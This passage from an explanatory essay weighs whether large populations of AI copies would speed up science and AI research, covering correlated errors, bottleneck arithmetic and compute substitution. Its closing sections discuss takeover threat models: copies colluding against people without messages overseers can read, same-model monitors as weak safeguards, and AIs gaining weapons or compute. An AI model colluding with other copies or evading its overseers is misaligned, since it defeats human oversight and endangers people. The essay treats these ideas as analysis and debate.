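This ceiling applies only to pooled judgements. Copies that write different parts of a program do not need to disagree, and repeated attempts at a problem need only one success. But a blind spot that all copies share can make every attempt fail.

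Nobody has measured a value of r that holds for all tasks, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that even different models often make the same mistakes. On a leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

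Copies of one model are probably even more alike. Two closely related Llama models from Meta picked the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong. These agreement rates suggest that a vote among copies is worth much less than a vote among the same number of independent experts, though they are not values of r and so can't go directly into the formula.

Models also tend to repeat themselves on questions with no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 such questions, collecting 50 answers per model to each question. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

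*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that those scores make the answers look more alike than they are. It found that two answers to the same question typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a style. Some convergence remained after the researchers allowed for this. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. People might often choose a river too, but neither team compared the models' answers with people's.

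### Can an owner make the copies differ?

One reply is that copies need not be used as identical workers. Their owner can give them different roles, information and tools. The evidence so far is mixed:

- **Roles.** Schaeffer and colleagues tried reworded requests, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest versions, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas, which allows for how common each one is, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet instruction, too small a change to rule out chance. The rewording seems to have changed how the models wrote more than how many ideas they had.
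- **Different models.** Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web searches. Mixed teams with a leader scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member.
- **Information.** In the same study, the large gains in financial analysis came when agents examined different sources. This is more encouraging, though the agents were also dividing the work, so it isn't a clean test of whether their errors became less alike.

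Carlini also gave some of his copies special jobs, such as removing duplicated code, making the compiler faster or criticising its design. He did not compare this with a team of copies that all had the same role. OpenAI's groups had different approaches to explore, but there was no comparison there either. Different information looks more promising than different personalities, because reading something new gives a copy a reason to reach a different conclusion.

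### What copies can do that human teams cannot

Dwarkesh Patel argues in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* that people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and too little to the advantages of being digital. A company could copy its best AI engineer, or a whole team that works well together, and put copies of that team on a thousand projects. A central model could then absorb what all the copies had learned through written summaries, exchanged internal representations or direct changes to its parameters. Patel was only 25 percent sure that firms would work roughly like this.

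Companies already routinely copy their best AI worker, and they can also replace a whole AI workforce at once. During the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version of its model when it became available.

Methods for sharing what one copy has learned are much less advanced. Each of Carlini's copies started a session with no information about the project and spent a lot of time working out its current state, so he told them to keep detailed notes for one another. OpenAI's groups received each other's findings through new instructions. In both cases the copies shared text, much as human colleagues do, and text omits some of what a copy has learned. Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that models could one day exchange their internal activity directly. Patel thinks that might not always be better, because having to express something briefly can turn information into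 insight.

### Would they be "yes-men on servers"?

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that more copies of such models would produce great science. In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), he replied to Amodei that current methods would produce "a country of yes-men on servers" rather than a country of geniuses. Wolf says he went from straight-A student to mediocre researcher because he could answer other people's questions but found it hard to challenge what he had learned. He thinks AI models have the same weakness. The hardest benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, whereas Copernicus had to reject what everyone around him believed. Wolf estimates that such breaks with accepted belief happen only once or twice a year but account for most scientific progress.

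If he is right, each attempt has almost no chance of success at the work that matters most, and even a very large number of attempts may produce nothing. Pooling the copies' opinions would only repeat the accepted view with more confidence. A good new question is also much harder to recognise than a correct proof.

Mathematical results from late 2026 are the best test of this so far. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Human experts had worked through the proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*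 that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

Wolf had written that language models had not yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. That claim is no longer safe, but his main objection still stands. In a postscript to the essay, he predicted that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, and said this would not be the kind of breakthrough he meant. Fortune (2025) reported that he compares such achievements to mastering Go, and considers inventing the game the greater achievement. Riemann posed his question in 1859. The Navier–Stokes result was more surprising. One mathematician told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago "nobody believed" the equations could break down in this way. But people at OpenAI told some of the agents to look for a breakdown.

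A proof can also settle a question without helping anyone ask the next one. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The October proof is a better example of AI work that people can learn from.

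The Riemann proof is weak evidence about whether many copies achieve more than one. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument. It is unclear from this description how many copies of Claude took part, so the proof shows what a strong model and a mathematician can do together, but not how much extra copies added.

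Wolf's objection is weaker where success is easy to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. Shulman's feedback loop relies on such work, because people already know they want faster chips and more efficient software, and can measure whether they have them. The objection applies more strongly to Amodei's hopes for science, where the copies might also have to find questions nobody has thought to ask.

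## What would limit a population of AIs that works well together?

Skilled copies that cooperate well would still need things that thinking alone can't supply, such as laboratory results, factories and legal permission. Amodei, one of the argument's proponents, describes these limits in detail in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He rejects both the idea that a country of geniuses would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

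### Amodei's five limits

Economists use "marginal returns to labour" for the extra output that one more worker brings when everything else stays the same. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both pilots and planes. Once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He suggests that we think about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much more intelligence would help with a given task, and how soon. He lists five things that could hold back progress when intelligence is plentiful:

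- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each one builds on the last.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so small errors in measuring them soon ruin any prediction. Even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
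- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight, though both work technically.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects these limits to hold AIs back heavily at first, but he thinks AIs would gradually find ways around most of them, though never around physical laws. For example, AIs might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals, or help to build a bigger accelerator.

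His main example is biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Some discoveries also came long after they were possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. And because many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, different groups of copies could work on them at the same time.

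Overlooked ideas that later worked are a good reason to expect large numbers of AIs to help, but hindsight may make this reason look stronger than it is, because we forget the many ideas that looked equally promising and failed. Ten times as many discoveries also wouldn't mean ten times as many treatments right away, since trials on people often take years.

In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (October 2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he thinks human imperfections and current institutional and legal constraints are more binding than Amodei believes. Cowen doesn't argue the point there, but these constraints might last longer than the others because regulators and voters can refuse a change, whereas missing data can be made up for with a better experiment.

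In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman accepted that legal restrictions on building are a significant burden in rich countries, and that they have raised housing prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. But he pointed out that China and Dubai have built cities very quickly, and he expects more places to allow building when the rewards are much larger. A few permissive countries might be enough for factories and power plants, but they would help less with a medicine that every country's regulator has to approve separately.

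A commenter in an online discussion of Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thought even Amodei was too cautious, and argued that human-like robots could carry out physical experiments at least ten times faster than people. Robots would help where manual work is the slow part, but they couldn't speed up a biological process such as aging in mice.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

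Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 90 thinking and 10 waiting for a laboratory test. If AI does the thinking 10 times as fast, the project takes 19 days. At 100 times as fast, it takes 10.9 days. Even if the thinking takes no time at all, the project still takes 10 days, so it can never go more than 10 times as fast as before. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole project goes

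1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Amodei's copies think 10 to 100 times as fast as people. In this example, going from 10 to 100 times saves about eight days, and any further increase saves less than one.

This limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many can run at once. With a thousand laboratories, copies could finish a thousand such projects in the same 10 days. They could also look for a faster test. One that took five days instead of 10 would raise the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 20.

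The calculation assumes that no amount of thinking can replace any of the waiting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the more hopeful assumption that extra thinking can always partly make up for a shortage of other inputs. Labour accounts for about 70 percent of US spending on research and development, so the paper gives thinking a weight of 0.7 in research effort. A thousand times as much thinking, with everything else fixed, would then produce 1,000^0.7, or about 126 times, as much research effort, and further thinking would keep increasing it without limit. However, spending shares show the effect of a small increase in research labour, and they may be a poor guide to the effect of a thousandfold increase.

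### Shulman's answer to economists

Economists who expect bottlenecks can point to computers, which have become enormously more powerful without speeding up growth. Shulman replied to Wiblin that people can do every kind of job, while computers have managed only a few. Even a larger human workforce raises output in proportion only after businesses have built the extra offices, machines and factories. Japan has few natural resources per person, but its large population can still produce great wealth.

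He uses the example of "computers", the people who once did calculations for a living, to show why extra computing power has been worth so much less. Machines now do billions of times as many calculations as those people did, but the calculations are not worth billions of times their wages, because other kinds of work didn't keep up.

This answers one part of the bottleneck argument well. If computers have added little to growth because they could do only a few tasks, AI that can do the rest should add much more. Shulman's case also depends little on predicting complex systems. He accepts that an economy a trillion times larger might forecast storms only a week or so further ahead, but it could still build more factories of the kind it already had.

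Shulman's answer still leaves a delay while capital adjusts, because a company with spare chips can start new copies far faster than anyone can build a laboratory or a power plant. Human workers also do physical work, so copies that work only through a computer would need robots before they could double every kind of work. Shulman expects those robots to follow. His comparison is therefore better evidence about how large an AI economy could eventually become than about what a sudden increase in copies would achieve in its first year. However large the workforce grows, it would also still have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence.

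### AI research as a test case

AI research is a useful test case because Shulman's feedback loop depends on it and it needs no patients or laboratory animals. Its main input apart from thinking is computing power, because researchers test ideas by training and running models. AIs doing this research would also need chips to think, so with a fixed supply of chips, running more of these AIs would mean running fewer experiments.

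How much a shortage of computing power would limit AI researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and researchers can make up for scarce computing power by choosing and designing their experiments better. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits progress. At zero, extra researchers don't help at all without extra experiments.

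*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a standard formula for combining the two inputs. The table applies this formula with equal weight on each input and shows how many times research effort would grow if the number of researchers rose while computing power for experiments stayed the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | 1,000 times the researchers | 1 million times the researchers |
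|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 266 | 250,500 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, increasing the number of researchers from 1,000 times to 1 million times the original number adds almost nothing to research effort, but if it is 2, the same increase multiplies research effort by more than 900.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the real figure from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more a company increases its computing power per employee in response to such a change, the more easily one can replace the other. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers and computing power looked like strong substitutes.

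A second version counts experiments near the size of the company's best models instead of raw computing power. The best models grew so quickly that the cost of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, even as each calculation became cheaper. Yet companies still spent a growing share of their research money on computing power, presumably because they couldn't replace experiments with more researchers. The estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so researchers and experiments looked like near-perfect complements.

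The two versions differ on whether small experiments are good enough. If a test on a model a thousandth of the size reliably shows what will work at full size, researchers can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers' skill at predicting full-size results from small tests stays constant. A large population of AI researchers might become better at it, but we can't learn from data on human researchers whether they would.

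The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. That assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line of 1, when they calculated computing prices differently.

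The answer matters most for whether the feedback loop could speed up on existing chips, through better software alone. If the elasticity is above 1, the loop could speed up, provided that AI improved faster than new ideas became harder to find. If it is below 1, the loop could speed up only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu think that is implausible, partly because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers. If ideas didn't become easier to find, the copies would have to wait for more chips.

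Besides a lack of experiments, tasks that only people can do could be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all need doing, including some that only people can do. In this model, better technology gets more AI work out of each chip, which amounts to having more copies, and also reduces the share of tasks that need a person. More copies can't remove a bottleneck in tasks that no copy can do, so that share has to fall too.

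### What AI companies report

AI companies already use AI for much of their research, so they offer some direct evidence. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Yet the company's August Risk Report estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

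The bottleneck arithmetic shows how both can be true. If research is less than twice as fast, it still takes more than half as long as it would without AI. The remaining time may be spent choosing what to try, running experiments and checking results. Claude is improving at some of this work too. In an internal Anthropic experiment, it chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

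None of this shows what would happen if AI did all the research. In Anthropic's scenario for full self-improvement, computing power is the only remaining limit on the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A Google DeepMind report, summarised in i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, leaves open whether progress would accelerate sharply or level off once experiments and chip production couldn't keep up. In a joint statement published by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leaders and staff of the main Western AI companies said they believe they could be close to automating AI research, but agreed that it is hard to predict exactly how much this would accelerate progress.

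### Would the copies act together?

Karnofsky's conclusion that AIs could defeat humanity also depends on the premise that they would share an aim and act on it together. He assumed this for the sake of argument, and several readers challenged it in the comments on his Cold Takes post.

One commenter thought it unlikely that the "AI workers of the world" would unite, because companies would run most AIs and would use other AIs to oversee them, probably quite effectively. People who argue that AIs could conspire often assume that the AIs can inspect one another's code or merge their goals. Each company could inspect its own AIs, but it is unclear why another company's AIs would be able to. The commenter wasn't entirely reassured, because AIs, companies, states and individuals would all still pursue their own ends, and nobody knows how to make the whole system serve humanity.

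Karnofsky replied that this seemed to assume powerful methods for making AIs do what their owners intend. He didn't think we should take such methods for granted, and said the question was outside the scope of his post.

The commenter answered that the objection was about trust. To act together against people, AIs must want to, be willing to and be able to, and any method that lets them trust one another could also help their overseers. Karnofsky had suggested in a footnote that AIs could coordinate by email. The commenter asked whether a person could then pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan, or whether the overseers could read the messages. If AIs can easily verify one another's intentions, people should find it easier to verify them too. The commenter concluded that anyone who imagines AIs trusting one another easily while people find oversight impossible must explain the difference.

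Other readers asked why AIs with different goals wouldn't fight one another. One reply was that they might still form a coalition if each expected to benefit, as people sometimes do. Karnofsky agreed, and added that he would feel "extremely nervous" if safety depended mainly on a failure to cooperate among AIs that each wanted to defeat humanity. This is a fair argument against relying on disagreement between AIs as the main protection, but it doesn't show that they would manage to cooperate, and the point about trust remains a good one.

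The objection about different owners is weaker when all the copies belong to one company. Copies of the same model can predict one another well, because each can consider what it would do in the other's place. They might therefore act together without sending any messages for an overseer to read. The similarity that makes their votes less useful could thus make a conspiracy easier, and an overseer that was another copy of the same model might be a poor safeguard. Similarity also helps people, who can put one copy in a staged situation to learn how the others would probably behave, as long as it can't tell that the situation is staged. Copies with the same parameters also don't necessarily share an aim, since each might care only about finishing its own task.

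A takeover also might not need a large population. A few copies that controlled weapons could do more damage than millions doing office work, and governments in a military race might give them that control willingly. Karnofsky argues that keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because any AI that gained access to enough computing power could make more copies. He quotes Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If that is right, Karnofsky's warning could still hold even if a company can run far fewer copies than estimated, although Shulman's feedback loop would then lose much of its workforce.
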